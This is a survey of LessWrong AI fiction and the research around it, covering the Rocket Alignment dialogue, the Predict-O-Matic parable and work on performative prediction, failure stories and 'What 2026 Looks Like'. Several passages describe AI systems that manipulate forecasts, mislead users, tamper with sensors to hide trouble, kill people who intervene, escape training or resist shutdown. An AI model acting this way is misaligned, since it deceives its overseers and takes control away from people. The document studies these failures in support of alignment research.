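# Fiction and AI parables on LessWrong, 2017 to 2022

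## The relaunched forum, its annual Review and "The Rocket Alignment Problem", 2017 to 2018

LessWrong is an internet forum about how to reason well and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, started it in 2009 to host his essays on rationality. By the mid-2010s, many of its best writers had moved to their own blogs. In September 2017, a small team under Oliver Habryka opened a rebuilt version with new software, moderators who chose posts for the front page, and a voting system that gave more weight to members with more karma, the score that posts and members receive from readers' votes.

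Much of the discussion there concerned alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. People worried most about powerful agents, systems that choose actions for their expected effect on the world. No agent more capable than its makers existed in 2017, so anyone who wanted to argue about one had to invent a case. Yudkowsky had set a precedent for doing this in fiction. Many of his essays were fables or dialogues, and between 2010 and 2015 he wrote a Harry Potter novel to teach scientific reasoning. Members went on to write parables, which are short stories or dialogues that make one argument easy to grasp. Some also wrote vignettes, which are concrete histories of the future meant to be plausible rather than entertaining.

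### The annual Review

Karma records what readers thought of a post in the week it appeared. To find out what they thought later, the moderators began a yearly Review at the end of 2019, starting with the posts of 2018. Members nominate posts at least a year old, write reviews of them, and then vote. Each voter has 500 points to allocate, and strong votes use up disproportionately more points than weak ones. In the first year, one voter used 465 points on a vote of −30 against an essay. By the Review of 2022, voters chose among set grades, which gave a weight of one to a good post, four to an important one and nine to an extremely important one.

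Few members voted in the annual Review. For 2018, 59 of 430 eligible members voted, on 75 posts, according to the results post *2018 Review*. In *2019 Review*, the moderators Raymond Arnold and Oliver Habryka counted 88 voters on 116 posts. The number of voters rose to 211 for 2020, according to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, and to 238 for 2021. Only members with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first year, and the published ranking for 2019 is also based on votes from members above that threshold.

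The middle of the ranking is noisy because so few people voted. The median post of 2018 drew 17 votes, and two or three people casting moderate votes could shift a post's score by 10 to 15 points, enough to move it about ten places. The moderators thought the very top of the ranking was much more secure. They were also somewhat reassured that the vote followed karma only loosely (one member put the correlation for 2018 at 0.355), since a Review that reproduced the karma ranking would have been wasted work. A high rank is decent evidence that committed members still valued a post a year or more later, but it is poor evidence that the post persuaded anyone outside the forum and no evidence that its argument is right.

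The table lists the main stories that did well enough to appear in the results, and a few pieces that are only partly fiction. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* number their lists from zero, so the places below for those years are one higher than the printed numbers.

| Year | Story | Author | Place | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "The Rocket Alignment Problem" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2nd | In a world without orbital mechanics, a researcher explains why a rocket pointed at the Moon will miss it. |
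| 2018 | "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated" | Abram Demski | among the top ten AI posts | Hand-drawn slides show how a troll who chooses which proofs to reveal can push a mathematician's beliefs up or down, and how to prevent it. |
| 2019 | "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" | Abram Demski | 3rd | The makers of a prediction machine come to fear that its forecasts shape the events they describe. |
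| 2021 | "What 2026 Looks Like" | Daniel Kokotajlo | 9th | A vignette follows AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. |
| 2021 | "Another (outer) alignment failure story" | Paul Christiano | 18th | People hand the economy to AI systems that keep every measurement looking good while control slips away. |
| 2021 | "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" | Andrew Critch | 20th | Automated companies compete and trade until humans can no longer stop them. |
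| 2021 | "Feature Selection" | Zack M. Davis | 31st | A learning system, addressed as "you", wakes among streams of data and has to predict them. |
| 2021 | "Working With Monsters" | John Wentworth | 36th | People split by a question on which each side finds the other monstrous still have to work together. |
| 2022 | "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" | Gwern Branwen | 7th | An AI system escapes from a training run and seizes the world. |
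| 2022 | "Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth" | Veedrac | 23rd | A harmless-looking request to a language model ends in a dangerous agent. |
| 2022 | "The Redaction Machine" | Ben | 32nd | In 2351 a machine restores a woman to her early twenty-first-century self. |
| 2022 | "Eliezer's latest story, past 1M words" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 51st | The post points readers to the long serial *planecrash*. |
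| 2022 | "Lies Told To Children" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 77th | Someone from an invented, better-run civilisation looks back on the lies adults told there on purpose. |
| 2022 | "everything is okay" | Tamsin Leake | 96th | A resident describes daily life after alignment has gone well. |

The 2020 posts that drew the most attention were not fiction. Voters as a whole ranked a Covid risk calculator first, while those with 1,000 karma or more preferred a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. *2020 Review Article* surveys that year's better-supported posts and sorts them into seven groups, none of which is fiction.

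First place for 2018 went to "Embedded Agents", in which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant laid out open questions about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Yudkowsky's dialogue, which came second, was from the same institute and explained the same research through an analogy about getting a rocket to the Moon.

### Beth, Alfonso and the cannonball

Yudkowsky published "The Rocket Alignment Problem" in October 2018 on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he had co-founded in 2000. MIRI worried about AI systems that might end human life, but its researchers spent their time proving theorems about idealised agents that nobody would ever build. Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue as a reply to outsiders who found this baffling.

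"The Rocket Alignment Problem" takes place in a world where engineers have aircraft and some idea of rockets, but nobody has found Newton's laws or invented calculus, and educated people think the Sun circles the Earth. Alfonso, a sceptic, has read speculation that "spaceplanes" might attack cities, or that evil spirits in the heavens might possess them. He visits Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares its initials with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Beth's main concern is that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon, or at anything else in the sky, so it makes no difference whether Google or North Korea launches it. She is less worried about ill-intentioned pilots and has no interest in spirits. The spirits stand for the robots that turn evil in newspaper stories, and aiming the rocket stands for AI alignment.

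Alfonso suggests pointing the rocket's nose at the Moon and letting the pilot steer. Beth cannot prove that this fails, but the rocket seems to miss even in the drastically simplified cases she has looked at, where there is no air and rockets fly in straight lines. She doubts that adding real-world complications would make it hit.

Beth's favourite simplified case is the "tiling positions" problem. She wants to know how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the Earth, returning each time to where it started. Anyone with school physics can now solve this. A ball moving at speed v in a circle of radius r accelerates towards the centre at v²/r, and near the ground gravity supplies an acceleration g. Setting the two equal gives v = √(gr). With g at 9.8 metres per second squared and r at 6,370 kilometres, the speed is about 7.9 kilometres per second, and the ball returns in 84 minutes.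 The same law explains why the Moon stays up and why the Earth does not fall into the Sun. Beth hopes that work on her cannonball will lead to this kind of broader understanding, though she admits that the problem may turn out not to matter.

The counterpart at MIRI was the problem of tiling agents. An AI system that can rewrite itself or build a successor should first be able to verify that the new version will keep the old goal, and the new version should be able to do the same for the next. Formal logic makes this surprisingly difficult. The natural way for the first agent to trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms is to rely on the principle that whatever those axioms prove is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. If a system of the usual kind proves "if P is provable, then P", it already proves P, so a system that proved the principle for every P would prove everything,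 including falsehoods. The agent can give its successor weaker axioms instead, but then each generation is weaker than the last. MIRI did not expect a real AI system to break down over Löb's theorem, just as Beth does not expect to launch rockets from a cannon. The researchers took the problem as a sign that they did not understand how an agent could trust its own reasoning.

Alfonso complains that cannons belong to "Good Old-Fashioned Space Travel", which he says everyone knows is a dead end. His complaint parodies the charge that MIRI's logical agents were a relic of "good old-fashioned AI", the programme of writing intelligence as explicit symbolic rules, which machine learning had overtaken. Beth has written at length on why space cannons cannot work. She uses them because gunners have had good mathematics since the sixteenth century, so she can say precisely where an ideal cannonball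 would land. She cannot even prove that a rocket with varying thrust in real air will not fly round the Earth in a square.

A second project puzzles Alfonso more. Beth's colleagues add up enormous numbers of tiny vectors and study how the sum approaches a limit, which readers will recognise as integral calculus. They call it "logical undiscreteness" and use it because they repeatedly need to work out a rocket's changing position from its changing acceleration. The name plays on logical uncertainty, a real research topic at MIRI, which concerns how confident a reasoner with limited time should be in a mathematical statement it has neither proved nor refuted. Ordinary probability theory is little help because it gives every theorem a probability of one from the start. Demski's untrollable mathematician belongs to the same line of work.

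By this point Alfonso suspects that Beth wants the comfort of mathematical certainty in a world where it sometimes rains. In the dialogue's central argument, Beth answers that a proof about a rocket in a vacuum guarantees nothing about a real one, but engineers who had the proof might be able to add steering jets and reach the Moon. She wants to raise the chance of success from about zero, not from 99% to 100%. Precision also lets people find each other's mistakes. When she asks Alfonso to sketch the path of his own rocket, he replies that it goes from the Earth to the Moon, which is too vague for anyone to refute. Beth concludes that a plan that merely sounds plausible has roughly no chance of working in practice, while one that looks completely solid might deserve an 85% chance under the best conditions.

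### Does AI have its Newton?

Readers know, as Alfonso does not, that Newton's laws exist, that they are short, and that the engineers who reached the Moon relied on them. So each time Beth asks for patience, readers know she will be proved right. Without that knowledge, they would see someone who insists that an undiscovered theory is indispensable, cannot say what it will look like, and tells every critic that he expects too direct a connection between her work and its use, all of which a crank could also do. MIRI and its critics disagreed about whether alignment has a missing theory of this kind and whether anyone needs it. By choosing rockets, Yudkowsky settled both questions in Beth's favor for his imaginary world.

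If the dialogue had been about steam engines instead of rockets, Alfonso would have been the hero. Engineers built working steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory in 1824. They could work without one because a burst boiler killed only the people near it, and everyone else could still build a better one.

One reader who was new to MIRI's research when the dialogue appeared said it left them less convinced of the agenda. They did not see why the analogy should count as strong evidence, and they expected AI researchers to be much more competent than Alfonso's engineers. Defenders answered that Yudkowsky meant to show what kind of difficulty MIRI saw, not to argue that MIRI was right to see it. On that reading, the dialogue is still somewhat useful for testing objections. The objection that MIRI's mathematics is too simple for the real world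 would also have ruled out Newton's work on cannonballs, so it is not a sufficient reason to dismiss MIRI. Critics need an argument that applies to AI but would not have applied to celestial mechanics.

"The Rocket Alignment Problem" barely mentions the claim on which the case for working out the theory in advance rests, that the first serious failure could be the last. A reviewer in January 2020 thought the omission helped sceptics, who could say that if conditions in space are different, people will find out by launching things. Another reader wrote the missing exchange, in which Beth says that a rocket that flies high enough and misses the Moon destroys the Earth. Yudkowsky comes closest to the point when Beth remarks that steering fins may stop working at great height, so that a pilot on a bad course could no longer correct it. When Alfonso asks why, she puts off answering.

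Much of the argument depends on those fins. Since 2018 developers have trained language models to follow instructions through human ratings and a lot of trial and error, without the sort of theory Beth wants. This counts against reading her zero per cent as covering every AI system built without one. It counts less against the claim about height, since methods that correct today's models might still fail on a system that understands those methods better than its makers do. The reviewer's imagined sceptic proposed finding out in stages, with systems slightly smarter than people held behind strong safeguards. The imagined defender replied that a slightly clever system and an extremely clever one aren't guaranteed to behave alike, and the rocket analogy can't settle that disagreement.

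The history of spaceflight is also messier than either side in the comments suggested. One commenter was encouraged that the first crewed landing succeeded on the first attempt, but granted that there had been trial and error on easier problems first. The Soviet probe Luna 1 was meant to hit the Moon but missed it in January 1959, after several earlier launches had failed outright. The engineers all knew Newton's laws, and they reached the Moon with that theory and a series of failures they could recover from.

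The same reviewer pointed out that Beth knows where the Moon is and what landing on it would mean, whereas nobody has an equally clear description of an AI system that does what people want. Even a complete theory of how agents behave would therefore leave part of the problem open. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that Newtonian mechanics would be very useful to a first Moon mission but not enough. Someone who set out for the Moon in 1400 would lack chemistry, materials science and precision engineering as well as the mathematics, and would do best to invent systematic science first. Nobody knows what alignment researchers are missing, so nobody knows which of these positions they are in. The analogy therefore concludes that theoretical and engineering work are both reasonable, which seems right.

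The dialogue had mixed results as a teaching tool. Some readers never realised that its world lacks calculus, and Yudkowsky reworded the opening line to hint at it. One gave up on the back-and-forth after half a dozen paragraphs. Another spent five minutes looking for the deep connection between tiling positions and tiling agents before deciding that it was mostly a pun. But a member who had followed MIRI for some time wrote that the dialogue finally helped them understand why its researchers cared about such problems, which was that the problems exposed confusions, not that they predicted how real systems would fail. There is little evidence that the dialogue won over sceptics. During the Review, a participant noted that it was one of the most nominated posts of the year but still had no review, and asked to hear from the readers it was written for.

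### What became of the programme

From 2013, MIRI focused mainly on research into the foundations of agency, which Beth's projects represent in the dialogue. In 2017, before the dialogue appeared, it moved most of its effort to more engineering-heavy research. In December 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that the newer research had largely failed. The Agent Foundations team continued at about the same size. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because it thought technical work would probably not succeed in time.

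The team lasted until mid-2024. MIRI announced in its June newsletter that Garrabrant and his colleagues would leave to work independently, because Soares and Yudkowsky had grown increasingly pessimistic that such research would yield significant results soon enough. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (posting as abramdemski, 2024) wrote more bluntly that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), supporters said they had set up a new body, AFFINE, to house several of the researchers, and that it had raised relatively little money. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in this research to keep funding it, though he thought it better that the work existed than not.

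By December 2025, MIRI (2025) described itself as a communications team and a governance team, with a small amount of in-house alignment research. The communications team had about seven full-time staff and had spent most of the year on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares call for a halt to the race towards superintelligence. The newest items on MIRI's updates page in November 2026 were about advocacy and governance, including a memo on China's willingness to negotiate over AI.

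The missing theory may still exist, and alignment may still need it. MIRI's stated reason for working on it was how long it would take. In the dialogue, Beth calls rocket alignment the most urgent of the safety problems because it will probably take the longest to solve. Six years later Yudkowsky still thought alignment would take very long, so he had given up on solving it before advanced AI was built and was trying to stop that AI from being built.

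## "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", 2019

People worried about powerful AI agents often proposed building an "oracle" instead, a system that only answers questions or makes forecasts and leaves every action to people. In October 2019, Abram Demski published "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a story about such a system.

The Predict-O-Matic learns by something close to gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's internal numbers to reduce its error. It is meant only to predict accurately, but people act on its answers, and its makers begin to worry about this.

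### How a forecast makes itself true

People act on forecasts they trust, and their actions can change how likely the predicted event is. If training then compares the forecast with what happened, a forecast that made itself come true scores as well as one that would have been right anyway.

For illustration, suppose a bank's depositors read the machine's forecasts, and publishing a probability p of a bank run makes the true probability 3p² − 2p³. A forecast of 40% then calms depositors and lowers the true risk to 35%, while a forecast of 60% alarms them and raises it to 65%. The only forecasts that are still correct after depositors react are the fixed points 0, 0.5 and 1, which are the solutions of p = 3p² − 2p³.

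In the comments on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), John Maxwell's reply to the story, Demski distinguished several ways the machine could end up at one of the extremes.

The machine's forecasts of a bank run could drift towards an extreme. Suppose the engineers retrain it after every round, so that each new forecast equals the frequency of bank runs that the last one produced. Forecasts that start at 0.6 rise to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90, 0.97 and on towards 1, while those that start at 0.4 fall towards 0. This happens without anyone planning a bank run, because the engineers are just correcting an error at each step.

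A machine could also choose among self-fulfilling forecasts to lower its error. A common measure of error is logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. At a fixed point p, its expected value is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and about 0.69 when p is 0.5, so a machine that compared forecasts by expected loss would avoid 0.5, even though that forecast matches the true probability. It would have no basis for choosing the safe bank over the ruined one, because both are completely predictable.

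An inner optimizer is a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. It could plan over many questions, so it might give a poor forecast today to make people easier to predict next year. Its goal need not be accuracy. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, suggested that one of the hypotheses inside a predictor could be an agent. This agent would forecast correctly until it had gained influence, then issue a forecast meant to change the world irreversibly in its favour.

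Not all self-fulfilling forecasts are harmful. Money, for example, has value because people expect it to keep its value. Demski's list of failures includes a machine that upsets such expectations.

### Maxwell's dualist machine

Maxwell doubted that a predictor would make self-fulfilling forecasts by default, and offered $100 for a clear account of what could go wrong. Machine learning algorithms find patterns in the data they get, and treat data about themselves like any other data. Maxwell called this "dualism". A dualist Predict-O-Matic might learn that the world contains an accurate forecaster called the Predict-O-Matic, without connecting this to the forecast it is making.

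Maxwell compared the machine with a stock analyst who plans a column saying that a company is overvalued. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, so the company would no longer be overvalued. The analyst drops it and looks for a column that will stay true after people read it. An ordinary predictor does not perform this extra check. It also cannot use its own answer as an input, because it has not produced the answer yet.

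Evan Hubinger, who had co-written a paper on inner optimizers that year, thought that training would remove the dualism because it favours simple models. A model that has to predict itself would otherwise store the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its picture of the world, and sharing one copy is simpler. Maxwell answered that a system does not automatically know its own workings, just as people do not understand brains merely by having them. They did not reach agreement. Hubinger's argument applies only if the training data contain enough information about the model that it needs a self-model. Even then, shared machinery would help it predict its own forecast but would not by itself lead it to pick one forecast over another.

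Lukas Finnveden suggested that if the machine makes live forecasts and training scores them against what happens next, training will favour a version that takes account of its own effects, because it will make fewer errors. Maxwell had been picturing training on a fixed set of past cases, where no forecast can alter the outcome it is compared with. Finnveden agreed that the machine would probably stay dualist in that setting. He added that developers could easily move from one setting to the other without noticing, because correcting a model's live forecasts afterwards looks much like training it on records.

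Demski's own answer did not require the machine to have any information about itself. In his example, someone often asks the machine what they will do and tends to go along with the answer, which makes their behavior a little more predictable. The machine learns these patterns, especially the predictions that work well as suggestions, and the person becomes more predictable still. Neither is searching for a fixed point, but Demski told Maxwell that the two together amount to an optimizer.

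Kosoy offered a simple model of the same effect. When the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The machine assumes that its predictions have no effect, and predicts each outcome about as often as it has occurred in the past. If it predicts B with frequency f, then B occurs with frequency f + 0.01(1 − f), which is slightly higher, so the machine predicts B slightly more often in future. In the long run it drifts to predicting B every time. B is the more reliable of the two self-fulfilling predictions, and the one the machine would have made if it were choosing predictions to minimise its error.

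A month later Maxwell accepted much of this in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019). Operators can lead a machine step by step to a fixed point if they keep asking it the same question and it receives information about its previous answers. Two machines without self-awareness can do the same to each other if each receives the other's forecasts.

The prize, with $10 added for lateness, went to a commenter called Bunthut for a stranger case. Suppose the machine has a crude belief that "the metal box on your desk", which is in fact the machine itself, always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. You ask how likely your digital records are to survive for 100 years. That depends on how hard you work to protect them, which depends on what the box tells you, so the machine consults its belief about the box. The less secure your records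 are, the more you will spend on paper and paperclips, so the machine expects the box to give the lowest probability that would make itself true. The machine gives that answer, and it is correct, so the crude belief has become accurate because the machine held it.

### Performative prediction

The problem is much older than the story. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Later scholars replied that a correct forecast exists as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. For a single probability, a graph shows why. A continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side has to cross the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

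Researchers have called the subject performative prediction since 2020. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the real-world examples of stock-price models that guide traders and Zillow's house-price estimates, which affect what houses sell for. The story gave the problem a name on LessWrong, where the list of posts on *self fulfilling refuting prophecies* includes a collection of real-life cases from December 2020 that Nuño Sempere subtitled "Predict-O-Matic Problems".

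*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct study of the parable's question. It also uses a bank run as an example, in which a forecast p produces a true risk of p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%.

This bank's fate depends on how the developers train the machine. Suppose it starts with a forecast of 50%. In ordinary gradient training on live outcomes, each update treats the outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. The forecast slides down to 10%, and the bank is probably safe. (Ignoring the forecast's influence in this way is called a stop-gradient, an idea Demski had discussed in a non-fiction essay, *Partial Agency* (2019).) Reinforcement learning instead tries out forecasts and favours those that score well, so it rewards a forecast for making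 itself easier to fulfil. Under logarithmic loss, the forecasts of 10% and 90% tie at about 0.33. A forecast of 97% does better, at about 0.25, even though a run then happens only 94% of the time. Reinforcement learning would therefore probably ruin the bank.

The 97% forecast also corrects the forum discussion, in which Finnveden had expected a machine rewarded for being right to settle on fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions and leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. It exaggerates, because a more extreme forecast also makes the outcome more predictable. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. When there are only two outcomes, a specially designed scoring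 rule can make the gap as small as one likes, but only by weighting accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small gap.

Maxwell had in mind a machine that developers train on old records and then freeze. Training cannot reward such a machine for influencing events, which makes self-fulfilling forecasts less likely but does not rule them out. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that the model might search over possible forecasts by their expected score, or generalise from history in an unwanted way once its forecasts can affect events.

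### Selection without planning

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether training can produce predictors that give up accuracy now for accuracy later. One predictor is just two numbers, each a guess at a quantity that averages zero. Zero is the best guess for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict in the next round.

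Plain gradient descent almost never took advantage of this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The predictors then often made the bad guess, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent. Each learner was just a pair of numbers and could not plan, but selecting the ones that ended up with the lowest error was enough to produce what looks like a long-term strategy.

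The same addition had a similar effect in a simulated news recommender. It improved accuracy but also made users' interests change faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent such effects by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simplest tests but not in the recommender.

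One reviewer called the story incredibly useful as a concrete example, but strongly disliked part 9, which they read as showing the machine consciously influencing people's personalities at the expense of its short-term accuracy. They thought this contradicted the rest of the story, and would have minded it less if the machine had done it to maximise accuracy. The objection has some merit because giving up short-term accuracy requires either selection for later results or an inner optimizer, and simple feedback between a machine and its users provides neither. The experiments above show that selection can produce this behaviour without consciousness, at least in very small systems.

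### Asking "what if" instead

As a remedy, Maxwell's follow-up proposed asking the machine what will happen if everyone ignores its forecast, or if people take some particular action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example of why this helps. Suppose an epidemic is certain unless the authorities act, acting always prevents it, and they act whenever the forecast risk is above 50%. No single number is correct, because the authorities will prevent the epidemic if the forecast is above 50% and let it happen otherwise. (The argument from continuity does not apply because the response jumps at 50%.) But the forecast "certain if the authorities don't act, impossible if they do" is correct whatever they decide.

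In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that social events can always be predicted accurately in a certain statistical sense, however the predictions affect the data, but also that such predictions are often undesirable. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), research on performative prediction aims for models that work well on the data they bring about. A forecaster that caused a bank run and predicted it perfectly would meet that standard.

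Conditional forecasts also create a new incentive to mislead. In an example Hudson takes from earlier work, one action leads to a good outcome 50% of the time and another 25% of the time. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the user takes the better action, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it falsely puts the better action at 20%, the user takes the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

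Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete, so that each gains only by beating the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the user towards a predictable action, because that makes prediction easier for every forecaster. Hudson proved that this competition removes the incentive to mislead the user about the best action, and that without it, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove that incentive.

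Hudson also tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the forecasters became very accurate about the actions that users chose and less accurate about the rest, and users soon stopped benefiting from further training. With competition, users kept benefiting. Competition also removed most of the manipulation from forecasters that had already learned it. But Hudson had deliberately let training take account of each forecast's effect on the user's choice, so the simulation shows that competition can remove manipulation but doesn't measure how often manipulation would arise by accident.

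Neither Hudson nor Krueger and colleagues tested a large language model whose forecasts reach the public and whose developers keep retraining it on what people do next. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same cycle of prediction, changed behaviour and retraining, and presents such effects as common wherever predictions are about people.

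## Failure stories and "What 2026 Looks Like", 2021

Demski's parable is about a single machine, but in spring 2021 two researchers posted stories about a whole economy run by AI systems. People in these stories lose control gradually, and for a long time they have little to complain about.

In "Another (outer) alignment failure story" (April 2021), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, imagines a boom in which such systems run factories, investments and weapons. Their plans become too complicated for people to evaluate, so people judge them by results. Some systems cheat. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city as long as the reports from the city look good. Developers respond by penalising fraud discovered later and adding cameras, audits and sensors. This works, but it trains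 the systems to prevent reports of trouble, not necessarily trouble itself. No country dares to stop unless its rivals do too. Eventually the machines seize the sensors, make them show good news permanently, and kill or stop anyone who tries to intervene.

Andrew Critch's "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (March 2021) tells a story that begins with software that helps managers run companies. Companies that leave more decisions to the software work faster, so their competitors have to do the same. The most automated companies trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Regulators cannot follow the companies' deals, and the companies supply so many cheap goods that nobody can show a court any harm. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, it is too late to shut the companies down, and they use up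 the farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves, and both versions end the same way. He concludes that competition drives the outcome regardless of who takes each step, so fixing one AI system or one company would not prevent it.

Christiano disagreed about the cause. He explained in the comments that every machine in his own story is misaligned, because each tries to make things look good regardless of whether people get what they want. He thought that AI systems which tried to do what their users intend would also avert Critch's catastrophe. A company run by such a system could be just as automated and competitive, and would still spend its wealth on its shareholders, who need breathable air. Critch doubted that this was enough, because systems that each serve their owners can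 still do harm together. A shorter story in the same post is a better test of that claim than his production web, whose companies have bad objectives. In the shorter story, two countries set up automatic retaliation to deter each other, and a false alarm kills everyone. Catastrophe therefore does not strictly require misaligned systems, but how likely it is without them depends largely on whether well-aligned advisers would help their owners agree on limits.

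### One year at a time

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, thought that Christiano's stories came close to what was needed but complained that they had no dates, durations or numbers. (In the notes after his story, though, Christiano guessed that the change from a "kind of weird" world to runaway progress would take 3 to 30 years.) In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like", which he had written for a workshop on vignettes. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that followed from it, and so on to 2026.

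Kokotajlo argued that most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events aren't arranged to reach an ending or prove a point. Working forwards also forces an author to ask what would really happen next, and the answer may be more or less plausible than expected. He hoped that concrete stories would help people who argued in abstractions such as "fast" and "slow" takeoff. He quoted Buck Shlegeris, another researcher, who wanted someone to write down world GDP for every year until AI progress ran away. The only consistent path Shlegeris could write himself was a ridiculously fast one. Gwern's story of the following year takes that fast path.

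Kokotajlo found the work hard and often had to keep a development that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better. He expected reality to diverge quickly from his account, and he challenged anyone who held this against him to write their own history from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate.

A detailed history is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contains 35 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%. Eli Lifland, who later wrote a longer scenario with Kokotajlo, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that the team had to give its fictional AI systems a specific goal, and thought the one it chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. The method also tends to leave out surprises. An author who always picks the most likely next step will never write that Elon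 Musk buys Twitter, though any real five-year period contains several such events.

In the story, companies replace GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2022 with systems of similar size that can also handle images, and people enjoy talking to them. Programmers begin to build what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", programs that split a task among many calls to a language model and use some calls to check others. For example, when someone asks for a USB stick, a large bureaucracy recognises the request and passes it to a small one, which compares prices and places the order. Bureaucracies work badly at first because the models lose track of the task and produce gibberish. By 2025 developers care more about letting models run for longer than about making them bigger, and in 2026 assistants finally become useful.

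### The story and the events

In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (February 2025), Jonny Spicer graded 35 claims from the story's first three years and judged 19 fully right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. (These are the sums of the yearly counts; the post's printed totals are slightly off.) The share judged fully right fell each year, from 7 of 9 claims for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

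Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed some exceptions. The most detailed review is Collier's interview with Kokotajlo in the magazine Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), which goes through the story year by year.

| Claim in the story | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
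| Chatbots become popular and hype builds (2022–2023) | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and hype grew through 2023. | Right |
| The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue recoups this within about a year (2023) | Collier puts training costs above $100 million and OpenAI's annualised revenue above $2 billion at the end of 2023. | Broadly right |
| The US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs (2024) | The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022. | Right, but dated too late |
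| The chip shortage eases as new factories open (2024) | Most new factories opened late, and the shortage grew worse, especially for memory. | Wrong |
| Companies train nothing substantially bigger (2024) | Companies turned partly towards efficiency but also trained some bigger models. | Disputed |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts (2025) | Meta's system Cicero did so in 2022, against people who did not know it was an AI. | Three years early |
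| Developers let models run longer, in bureaucracies, before they answer (2025) | Models that reason at length and frameworks of several agents became standard. | Right |
| AI propaganda spreads, and the internet splits into ideological territories (2024–2026) | Some platforms took political sides, but no separate internets formed. | Mostly wrong |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings in whatever way users reward (2026) | Companies began with flat denials and then took different approaches. | Partly right |
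| Assistants become useful, but world growth does not speed up (2026) | AI agents now do long pieces of paid work. Kokotajlo thinks he underestimated the economic effect. | Right on assistants, unsettled on growth |

Graders disagreed about the story's claim about model size. Spicer counted it among the most impressive in the story, along with the estimate that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A reader pointed out that Grok-2, trained that year, took about 3 × 10²⁵. Collier listed the size claim among the things that did not happen, and Kokotajlo agreed. Both gradings are defensible because the claim gives no number for "substantially bigger".

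The bureaucracies are the best evidence for the method. Kokotajlo told Collier that he kept asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text well can learn to produce it, which makes it a chatbot. A chatbot can give better answers by writing notes to itself and looking things up first. Several such systems can call on one another and review each other's work. He predicted all of these steps in roughly the right order, though he thinks he was lucky with the exact years.

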